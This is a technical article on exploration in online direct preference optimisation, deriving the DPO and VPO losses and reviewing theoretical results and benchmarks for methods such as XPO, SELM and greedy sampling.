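# Encouraging novel responses when collecting preference data online for DPO

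## Preference data, DPO and the online training loop

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt, two complete responses and a label marking the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

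The original form of DPO trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the model being trained writes pairs of responses, a person or another model labels which response is better, and training continues on the labeled pairs. Online training usually produces better models, but only responses the model writes can be labeled. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed ways to make the model write responses it would otherwise rarely produce, so that each label provides more information. Nearly all of these methods start from the same loss and training loop.

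### From labels to a loss

Most of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

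The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because the probability depends only on the difference in rewards, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards. This ambiguity is harmless in ordinary DPO but causes difficulties once exploration terms are added to the loss.

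Training aims at a model π that earns high reward without straying too far from its starting point. The starting point is the reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Formally, π should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of π's responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over π's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability for the response and the reference model's. The KL strength β sets how strongly π is penalized for departing from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: reward estimates are accurate only for responses similar to the texts they were learned from, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

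This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The factor can be enormous. In practice β often lies between 0.03 and 0.1, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 2 becomes a factor of e^20, about 485 million. Suppose the reference model writes some excellent answer once in a million samples, and that its reward is 2 higher than that of everything else. The optimal model would write that answer 99.8% of the time. So the optimum can sit almost entirely on a text that hardly anyone would ever see by sampling from the reference model, which is the situation exploration methods exist for.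 (If the reference model gives a text a probability of exactly zero, the optimum does too.)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so computing it is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by reading the formula backwards, solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains, β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], is the implicit reward, a reward that one can read off the language model itself. Putting the implicit rewards of the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l into the Bradley–Terry formula, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

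loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

If β = 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.5 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 0.5, the implicit rewards are +0.05 and −0.05. Their difference is 0.1, so the modelled preference is σ(0.1), or about 0.525, and the loss is about 0.644. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693, so training has changed the preference only slightly. Reaching a modelled preference of 90% would take a gap of about 22 between the two log-ratios, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. Spread over a response of 300 tokens (word pieces), that is a shift of only about 0.07 per token.

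Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the change is larger when y_l has the higher implicit reward.

### Offline, online and iterative training

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the model is trained on those preferences. Practitioners often reuse public preference datasets instead. Both approaches are called offline DPO because the data stay fixed during training.

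Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with a loop. One round, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses to it from the current model.
3. Have a labeller pick the better one.
4. Add the labelled pair to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Minimise the DPO loss on the enlarged dataset; the result is the current model for the next round.

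In this textbook version, each round yields a single pair. Most experiments run iterative DPO, which has the same structure but uses a large batch of pairs in each round and far fewer rounds. The boundary between the two is a matter of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places the variants on one scale, according to how many weight updates pass before the copy of the model that writes responses receives the latest weights. Training is fully online if the copy receives them after every update, offline if it never does, and "semi-online" for anything in between.

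Published experiments usually run three large rounds. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the exploration method SELM, split a preference dataset into three equal portions and used one per round. The labeller is usually a reward model rather than a person. SELM uses PairRM, a small ranking model. Lanchantin and colleagues scored a set of sampled responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an alternative, online AI feedback, in which a general language model compares two responses and picks one. Each approach uses a model because collecting tens of thousands of new labels per round from people would be expensive and slow.

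Implementations also differ in which pairs they train on and whether they update the reference model, and both choices affect what exploration means. Xie and colleagues keep every old pair, as does the outline in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), whereas SELM trains each round only on that round's portion of the data. It ranks one new response against the two already in the dataset and keeps the best and the worst. SELM also replaces the reference model with the newly trained model after every round, while the textbook loop keeps the same reference model throughout.

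Online DPO can perform much better than offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test in which a judge model compares the model's answers with a baseline's. After correction for length, the win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Updating the copy of the model that writes the training responses only every ten steps still gave 81.6%, so updating it at every step made little difference. On the mathematics test Math500, where an automatic checker replaced the reward model, the gap was smaller, with 53.7% correct after offline DPO and 58.7% after online DPO.

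None of these runs included anything to encourage novelty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why the plain loop works anyway. If batches are large enough, each update makes the model's samples overlap more with those of the optimal model, so each batch is more informative than the last. In the paper's idealised setting, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), while a learner confined to the starting model's samples needs a number that grows with 1/ε². The minimum batch size depends on how badly the starting model covers good responses, and in bad cases it is exponentially large.

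New responses explain only part of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each method from the same initial dataset, using a separate reward model in place of the true preferences. Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%. Iterative DPO, whose labeller was a preference model fitted to that same dataset, reached 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three. They then trained offline again, but gave DPO the fitted preference model's probabilities as soft labels. This reached 68.0%, closing about half of the gap between offline DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO without any new responses. Exploration can only affect the part of the online advantage that comes from new responses.

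The same experiments show that the loop depends on the quality of its labeller. With 30% of the original labels flipped, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%.

The loop also tends to narrow what the model writes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply in every online and semi-online run on mathematics, though less in instruction following. Adding an entropy term to the loss did not reliably stop the fall. Xie and colleagues call this kind of loop, in which variety comes only from chance, passive exploration. Deliberate exploration makes under-sampled responses more likely, most often by adding a term to the loss, called an exploration bonus.

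### Two meanings of "novel"

The word "novel" has two meanings in these papers. Xie and colleagues use exploration to move away from the reference model, so for them a novel response is one that is rare under π_ref. *Self-Exploring Language Models* is motivated by the idea that the collected comparisons determine the reward in some regions but leave it uncertain in others. In that sense, a novel response is one from an uncertain region, unlike the responses already compared.

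Early in training the two senses of novelty roughly coincide, because the dataset consists mostly of what the reference model writes often, but later they diverge. For example, when asked why the sky is blue, a reference model might answer in plain paragraphs except for one time in ten thousand, when it writes a dialogue between a teacher and a child. If one such dialogue turns up in the first round and the labeller prefers it, by the third round the current model could be writing dialogues constantly and the dataset could contain hundreds of them. The next dialogue would still be very rare under the original reference model, and so novel in the first sense, but labelling it would add almost no information. A bonus that rewards distance from the original π_ref would still favour it. In a loop like SELM's, which replaces the reference model each round, the dialogue would soon stop counting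 as rare.

### What a pair leaves untouched

The case for seeking out novel responses is that the DPO loss contains the probabilities of only the two responses in each pair. Pan and colleagues prove that if the sampling process cannot produce a high-reward response, a gradient step does not change that response's probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the same in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, and add that the loss is the same for two models that differ only on responses outside the data. A model that minimises the loss therefore still minimises it after any redistribution of its probability among the uncompared responses.

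Taken literally, the theorem is too strong, because it assumes each response's probability can be adjusted independently. In a real network all responses share the same weights, and since probabilities must sum to one, raising some has to lower others. Kim, Bai and colleagues measured the effect of one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, an unrelated response barely changed, and a response close in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. With a full dataset, these side effects accumulated until many chosen responses lost probability. A pair therefore provides some information about similar responses, though rather haphazardly, and practically none about kinds of response that resemble neither member of any pair.

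By the same analysis, the size of the update for a response that does appear is proportional to the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the current model predicts, multiplied by how often the response appears in the data. A good response that the model underrates therefore produces a strong signal each time it appears, but the total is still negligible if it appears only once in a million samples.

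The effect of a new response also depends on whether it is used as the chosen or the rejected one. Pan and colleagues sorted five responses per prompt into quality tiers, trained on different combinations and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied. They also tried an online variant in which the chosen responses stayed fixed and the model supplied only the rejected ones, and found that it did little better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses (37.6% against 35.8%).

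A novel response is therefore most useful when it is good enough to be chosen. These tests used fixed sets of chosen responses, and in a longer loop a novel failure also has some value because it can correct an overestimate. Still, the practical aim is to find better responses, and the easy way is to sample several and keep the best. After two rounds of this, Kim, Bai and colleagues' model beat one trained on the original dataset in 58.6% of comparisons. But this method only helps with responses that the model already writes occasionally, and ordinary sampling may never produce an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

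## Can ordinary sampling find good responses the model rarely writes?

Xie and colleagues argue that passive exploration is not enough, because a model that relies on chance for variety is unlikely to write a new and correct proof. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A comparison teaches the model about the two responses in it and others like them, and almost nothing about the rest.
2. The loop starts at the reference model and moves away only as far as the labels push it.
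3. For some prompts, the best response is one that the reference model almost never writes.
4. The KL strength β is small enough that the optimal model would write that response most of the time anyway.
5. Nothing in the common responses hints at the value of the rare one.

If all five premises hold, the loop can find the rare response only by chance, which takes on average 1/p samples, where p is the response's probability. Premises 1 and 2 follow from the DPO loss and the training loop. The other three depend on the task and the settings, and most of the disagreement is about them.

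### A loop that stays where it started

Xie and colleagues proved this formally in Proposition 2.1 of their paper, for a case with a single prompt and two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model that can make online DPO fail for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one pair each. With a probability that does not shrink along with β, every model the loop produces in those rounds stays at least 1/8 short of the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective.

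Xie and colleagues give the construction in an appendix. It has two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 1/2. The reference model writes A with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and training chooses between only two candidate models, the reference model and the optimal one. In the first round both samples are almost certainly B, so the labeller compares B with itself. On such a pair the two implicit rewards cancel and the DPO loss is log 2 for every model. The candidates therefore tie. Xie and colleagues break the tie in favour of the reference model, so it also writes the next pair. The probability that every sample is B for 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%.

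Ordinary training would settle the tie the same way. A loss that is equal for all models has no gradient, so a model that starts at π_ref stays there. In this example, an exploration bonus is a different tie-breaking rule. If it favours the candidate that gives less probability to the responses already collected, training selects the optimal model after one round.

The reference model has an average reward of slightly more than 1/2. A model that always wrote A would have a reward of 1, minus a KL penalty of β·log(1/ε). This penalty is 1/8 for every β, because the construction makes A rarer as β falls. The reference model's shortfall is therefore close to 3/8 when A is very rare, so the theorem's 1/8 is conservative.

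| β | How often the reference model writes A | Rounds the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

In every row the optimal model writes A more than 99.9% of the time.

Six rounds is not many, but the proof's constants are loose. At β = 0.05, A could be as rare as 1 in 1,600 and switching to it would still gain slightly more than 1/8. The same proof then covers about 800 rounds.

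An older complaint about offline DPO is that it trains on texts the current model did not write. Sampling from the current model fixes that problem but not this failure. In the construction, every pair comes from the current model, and the loop still fails because the current model is still the reference model. Xie and colleagues add that poor coverage by the reference model would also make RLHF fail with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. So online DPO's large lead over offline DPO on benchmarks is not evidence that either method finds rare responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues, whose analysis explains much of that lead, accept the proposition and call a large first batch inevitable for any method that starts by sampling from the reference model. In their theory, on-policy sampling reduces the number of labels needed only after that batch.

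### What counts as a small β

The proposition covers most values of β used in practice, which go as low as 0.01 according to Kim, Yun and colleagues. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their own experiments, which the proposition does not cover.

That boundary means less than it seems to, because the result depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. The construction gives A an advantage of 1/2, which corresponds to raters preferring it 62% of the time. Rerunning the proof with an advantage of Δ gives a shortfall of at least Δ/4 for ½·exp(Δ/(4β)) rounds. At β = 0.1, the shortfall lasts 74 rounds with an advantage of 2 (an 88% preference) and about 11,000 rounds with an advantage of 4 (98%). A KL strength of 0.1 is therefore small if raters strongly prefer the rare response, and fairly large if their preference is weak.

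### Rare, or merely rare for one prompt

The theorem assumes that the best response is rare and does not measure how rare such responses are in practice. It also covers only one prompt, while a practical round covers thousands, usually with one labeled pair for each. Even a response with a probability of 1 in 518 will usually be missing from its prompt's pair.

Suppose, though, that the best answer to every prompt is a dialogue between a teacher and a child, and that each round has 20,000 prompts with two responses each. If dialogues have a probability of 1 in 518, the first round will produce about 77 of them. Since all prompts share the same network, that may well be enough for the model to learn to write dialogues. At 1 in 268,000, a dialogue would appear about once every seven rounds, and published experiments usually stop after three. So as long as what works for one prompt works for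 others, what matters is how rare a kind of response is across all prompts. Proofs are harder, because the idea that solves one problem often doesn't help with the next.

### Learning about a response without seeing it

The construction has only two responses, and they have nothing in common. Real responses share many features, so a model can sometimes learn the value of a rare response from similar common ones. Suppose each concrete example in an answer adds 0.1 to its reward, and the reference model usually includes none, one or two examples and almost never eight. The model can learn this trend from comparisons among the common answers. If it does, then at β = 0.02 it will raise the odds of an eight-example answer against a two-example answer by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, without ever having seen an eight-example answer.

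Passive exploration is good at correcting overestimates. If raters like more examples up to a point but find eight tedious, the model starts writing answers with eight, the raters reject them, and the new labels correct its estimate. It rarely finds good responses that the model underrates, because the model seldom writes them and so hardly any labels arrive to change the estimate.

However, shared structure does not always help. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the lower bound in a more general form. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the optimal model's probability for a response and the reference model's. It is roughly the number of samples needed from the reference model to find a high-reward response by chance. In the worst case, online DPO needs at least on the order of min(coverage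 coefficient, exp(R_max/β)) labels, where R_max is the largest possible difference in reward. This holds even when a few numerical features determine all the rewards.

Features help only if the sampled responses differ in them. If every common answer contains exactly one example, comparing common answers can't show how a second example would change an answer's quality. Kim, Yun and colleagues therefore measure coverage by how much the features vary among the sampled responses, compared with how much they vary under the optimal model. This measure is never larger than the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller, but in bad cases it is also exponentially large.

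Foster and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that samples from the model, however it explores, must draw at least on the order of the same number of samples. XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, avoids needing exponentially many labels, but no method that relies on sampling from the model avoids the computation. Deliberate exploration is therefore most useful when labels take more time or money to obtain than samples, as with human raters or slow proof checkers. In most published experiments, the labeller is a reward model that takes little compute to run, so saving labels matters less.

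### The case for greedy sampling

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 defend ordinary sampling. They study a method called greedy sampling. Each round, it fits a reward function to the labels collected so far, computes the KL-regularised optimal policy for that function, and samples the next responses from that policy. The method is greedy in that it makes no allowance for uncertainty about the reward function, but the model still samples at random rather than always writing its top-rated response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) notes that online DPO is equivalent to this procedure if each round minimises the loss exactly.

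These papers measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over all rounds. In ordinary bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, a greedy learner can settle on a bad option and never recover, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The usual remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable estimate that still fits the data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that with the KL penalty, the regret of greedy sampling grows only with log T, even without optimism. This matches the growth rate in T of the best results for optimistic methods, and greedy sampling avoids their compute-heavy uncertainty calculations.

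The proof uses the formula for the optimal model, which implies that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the optimum gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model's. The algorithm samples the second response of each pair from the reference model, so the data eventually include every response that any candidate might favour, and a greedy learner cannot stay trapped forever.

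But it can stay trapped for a very long time. The regret bound contains the same factor, e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The result is compatible with Proposition 2.1 because, in the construction of Xie and colleagues, the loop loses at least 1/8 per round for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, so its regret is exponential in 1/β but still well within the bound. Wu, Yang and colleagues left open whether their exponential factor is necessary. The two-response construction also traps their algorithm, since both sampled responses come from the reference model until A appears, so some exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable in the worst case, though perhaps with a smaller exponent.

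Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism in their simulations. But these used six possible responses and β = 1, so the optimal model could favour any response at most 2.7 times as strongly as the reference model did. A response that is very rare under the reference model therefore cannot be one the optimal model nearly always chooses, and Proposition 2.1 does not apply.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, extends the theory to penalties other than KL. Its log T guarantee is for an optimistic algorithm, and with the ordinary KL penalty the bound grows in proportion to 1/β. At β = 0.05 that factor is 20, while the corresponding factor in the bound for greedy sampling is 485 million. Comparing two upper bounds proves little by itself, but Proposition 2.1 shows that at least part of this difference is real.

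Kang counts only the loss from choosing the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest, whereas the usual regret penalises a model until its whole distribution matches the optimal one. On Kang's measure, the total regret of greedy sampling stays below a fixed bound however long the loop runs. The theorem requires every candidate reward function to have a single best response that beats all others by a minimum margin. Working through the constants for pairs shows that the bound grows at least as fast as exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 1/2 and β = 0.1, that factor is more than 10^17. In Kang's simulations, the errors nearly vanished within 100 rounds, but the reference model gave each of six responses the same probability, and β was between 1/3 and 1.

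Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, come closest to removing the exponential factor. They describe each response by a list of d features and allow circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For greedy sampling, they prove a regret bound that grows with (log T)² and only in proportion to 1/β. They assume feature coverage, which means that C_min, a number that depends on the set of available responses, is above zero. The bound grows without limit as C_min approaches zero. Their regret also counts the losses of only one of the two models that write the pair. The result supports the objection to premise 5 that a learner need not wait for each rare response separately when features connect the responses and the data cover those features.

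These results show that passive exploration eventually finds isolated, rare responses, but not that it finds them quickly at the values of β used in practice. They also show that it works well if the reference model already writes good responses fairly often, which is probably true for many ordinary chat prompts. Proposition 2.1 better describes the situation for hard proofs, where the reference model may never produce a correct answer in any practical number of samples.

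### Wider sampling without a bonus

A simple way to see more responses is to sample more of them. A common heuristic, which Lanchantin and colleagues also used, is to sample, say, eight responses and train on the ones that a reward model scores highest and lowest.

Drawing eight samples instead of two roughly quadruples the chance that a rare response appears. The chance per prompt rises from 0.4% to 1.5% for a response with a probability of 1 in 518, and to 1 in 33,500 for one with a probability of 1 in 268,000. In the two-response construction, this has about the same effect as raising β from 0.01 to 0.0112. A fixed number of extra samples multiplies the chance by a fixed factor, while the rarity that the theorem allows grows exponentially as β shrinks.

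Selection also helps because a good rare response, once sampled, almost always enters the training pair as the chosen response, provided the scoring model recognises its quality. If the scoring model has never seen anything similar, it may rank an excellent response in the middle of the eight, and the response then never enters the data. It may also overrate a bad response, and taking the highest of eight scores makes such errors more likely to determine the chosen response. When people supply the final labels but a scoring model picks the two responses they see, they can only reward novel responses that the model picked.

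Wu, Yang and colleagues tested a related heuristic, a tournament that picks the best of several samples as the second response. It performed about as well as greedy sampling, but this test also used β = 1, where rare responses are not a problem.

Wu, Shi and colleagues propose a version with a guarantee. Under the KL penalty, their second algorithm sometimes draws both responses from the current model. At least half the time, it instead draws one from a copy tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a copy tilted towards low ones. This resembles best-and-worst pairing, but without generating and discarding extra samples. The gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T once T is large. With rewards between 0 and 1, however, the tilt can multiply a response's probability by at most e (about 2.7), so a response that the current model almost never writes stays rare.

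Kim, Yun and colleagues go further by drawing only half of the pairs from the current model. The other half come from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that the features vary as usefully as possible in every direction. This method explores deliberately without using a bonus. In theory, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on how well the reference model covers good responses. But finding the fixed distribution requires optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of options but not for text.

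## Optimism as an extra term in the DPO loss: VPO and SELM

Passive exploration rarely corrects an underestimate. Optimism instead treats an uncertain response as good until the labels show otherwise, by acting on the most favourable reward estimate that still fits the data. In May 2024, two groups separately turned this rule into one extra term in the DPO loss. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) presented VPO in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, and Zhang and colleagues presented SELM. XPO, from the same month, is a third version.

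Suppose raters have compared many plain-paragraph explanations of why the sky is blue, so the reward of such an answer almost certainly lies between 0.4 and 0.6. They have seen few explanations written as a dialogue between a teacher and a child, whose reward could be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.3. A learner that compares the midpoints, 0.5 and 0.3, writes paragraphs and learns nothing about dialogues. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends, 0.6 and 1.3, and writes dialogues. If dialogues are as good as hoped, its answers improve immediately. If they are worse, raters reject them and the upper end of their range falls. Once it drops below 0.6, the learner goes back to paragraphs, having written only a limited number of poor answers.

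Optimism differs from seeking novelty for its own sake. If the reward of an answer in verse lies somewhere between −2 and 0, verse is as uncertain as dialogue. But an optimistic learner never writes verse, because even its highest possible reward is lower than that of a plain paragraph.

### The trouble with confidence intervals

The usual way to be optimistic is the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which computes a confidence interval for the reward of each option and chooses the option with the highest upper end. For a short list of options, computing the intervals requires little more than counting how often the learner has tried each one. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, it requires a d-by-d matrix that records which combinations of features the data cover. With one feature per weight, a 7-billion-parameter language model would need a matrix with 49 quintillion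 entries, and the intervals would still be approximate because a network's output is not linear in its weights.

According to Cen and colleagues, a key reason earlier online preference methods included no exploration is that confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks, let alone language models. *Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the problems with three alternatives in reinforcement learning generally. A learner can search for the most favourable reward function among those that fit the data well enough, but this is a hard constrained optimisation problem. It can draw a reward function at random from those that are plausible given the data, but sampling from that distribution is also hard. Or it can train several networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but this multiplies the computation required and has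 no theoretical guarantee outside simple settings. Researchers have tried several of these ideas on preference data, and Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, judge them generally too computationally demanding at the scale of language models.

Even with good intervals, an optimistic method would still have to find the response whose interval has the highest upper end among all possible texts. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that optimistic methods often lead to intractable optimisation problems outside the simplest settings.

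Theorists still use explicit bonuses. In each round of the optimistic algorithm of Wu, Shi and colleagues, one response comes from the current model and the other from the previous round's model. The algorithm then refits the reward function to all the labels, adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated rewards and computes the optimal model for the sum. Running this on a language model would require a reliable bonus for any text the model might write.

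### Fitting the data with a bias towards high rewards

VPO and SELM avoid confidence intervals by using reward-biased estimation, an idea that predates UCB. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, trace it to a 1982 control theory paper by Kumar and Becker.

Kumar and Becker started from a flaw in the obvious approach of fitting the most likely estimates and acting on them. A learner that does this eventually settles on one kind of answer, say plain paragraphs, and its estimate of their reward becomes accurate. Its estimate for dialogues may still be too low, but not too high, because then the learner would write dialogues and the labels would correct the estimate. The learner's estimate of the best achievable reward therefore ends up either correct or too low.

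Their remedy was an opposite bias. Instead of choosing the estimate that fits the data best, the learner chooses the one that maximises

fit to the data + α · (best reward achievable if the estimate is right)

The weight α grows without limit, so an underestimate is eventually corrected. But α grows more slowly than the number of observations, so the data come to outweigh the optimism term.

This rule favours uncertain options without computing the uncertainty. Take an option that the learner has tried n times, with rewards of unit variance. Raising its estimated reward by δ above the average observed reward worsens the fit by nδ²/2 and adds αδ to the second term. The best trade-off is δ = α/n, which is larger for options with less data. Hung and colleagues work this out for rewards that are linear in known features. Their rule ranks each option by its estimated reward plus a bonus proportional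 to the square of its uncertainty, whereas UCB uses the uncertainty itself. In the example above, the bonus is α/(2n), so with α = 100 it is about 5 for an option tried ten times and 0.006 for one tried 9,000 times.

The 1982 analysis guaranteed only that the long-run average reward would approach the best possible. Hung and colleagues proved that regret in the linear case grows no faster than √T·log T over T rounds. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Hung and Hsieh, 2022) proved a similar bound for a version with neural networks. Liu and colleagues extended the approach to a broad class of reinforcement learning problems with a method called MEX, and the proof of VPO's regret bound follows theirs.

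The second term was still difficult to handle because it depends on the best achievable reward, which has to be found by solving a separate optimisation problem for every candidate estimate. *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this nested structure forced Liu and colleagues to modify MEX considerably for practical use, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the original idea. In preference training with a KL penalty, the inner problem has an exact solution, given by the same formula that DPO relies on.

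### Deriving VPO

Let J*(r) be the highest value that any model can achieve if r is the true reward function:

J*(r) = max over π of { E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Let ℓ(r) be the ordinary loss for fitting a reward function, the sum over all labelled pairs of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). VPO, which stands for value-incentivised preference optimisation, chooses the reward function that minimises

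ℓ(r) − α · J*(r)

As it stands, this objective has no solution. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant c > 0 to the reward of every response to every prompt leaves ℓ(r) unchanged and raises J*(r) by c. Training could keep lowering the loss forever by increasing c, without learning anything about which responses are good.

Cen and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing the average reward. They choose a calibration distribution, π_cal, and consider only reward functions for which

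E[ r(x, y) ] = 0, with y drawn from π_cal

The average also runs over prompts, so a reward function can still shift up on one prompt and down on another. Such shifts cancel in J*(r), which averages over the same prompts.

The next step is to get rid of the maximum. Call the optimal model for r π_r. By definition,

J*(r) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π_r

According to the formula for the optimal model, the expression in square brackets equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Its average therefore doesn't depend on where the responses come from, and drawing them from π_cal instead of π_r changes nothing:

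J*(r) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π_cal

The first term is zero by the choice of calibration, which leaves

J*(r) = −β · E[ log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π_cal

As a check, suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards +1 and −1, the reference model writes each half the time, β = 1 and π_cal = π_ref. The optimal model writes the better response 88.1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.762 and its KL penalty is 0.328, so J*(r) is 0.434. The last formula gives the same value, because the two log-ratios are 0.566 and −1.434, and the negative of their average is 0.434.

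Every model is the optimal model for some reward function that satisfies the calibration condition, so training can search over models directly, as in DPO. Substituting implicit rewards into ℓ(r), and dropping log π_ref from the new term because training does not affect it, gives the VPO loss:

loss = (sum of the DPO losses of all pairs) + αβ · E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_cal

Optimism adds only the last term, which lowers the log-probability of responses drawn from π_cal. Computing it requires samples from π_cal and their probabilities under the current model. The formula needs no second network or uncertainty estimate.

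If π_cal is the reference model, J*(r) equals β times the KL divergence from π_ref to π_r. An optimistic reward function is then one whose optimal model differs greatly from the reference model. The extra term then breaks the tie in Xie and colleagues' two-response construction because it is much lower for the candidate that almost never writes B, so training picks that candidate after one round.

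When there are many possible responses, the formula specifies which ones to make less likely, but not which ones gain the probability they lose. The DPO loss limits changes in the odds between responses that raters have compared, and the network's shared weights largely determine the other changes. Li and colleagues dispute that novel responses gain the probability.

The new loss is also unbounded below in general. If π_cal can generate a response that has lost every comparison, driving that response's probability towards zero reduces both parts of the loss, and the second part falls without bound. The theory rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, training takes a limited number of steps and α is small.

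### VPO on language models

The online algorithm is the standard loop with the VPO loss in place of the DPO loss. The DPO part of the VPO loss is a sum over all the pairs collected so far, so with a fixed α, the optimism term has less relative weight as data accumulate.

The theory requires a π_cal that stays the same throughout training. In their language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues instead used the rejected responses that the model had written, a set that changes as the model does. DPO already pushes down the rejected response in each pair, with a weight that starts at β/2 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. The extra term therefore pushes rejected responses down a second time, with a weight of αβ that does not shrink. With α = 0.1, the second push starts at a fifth of the strength of the first, and the two are equal when the model predicts the label with 90% confidence.

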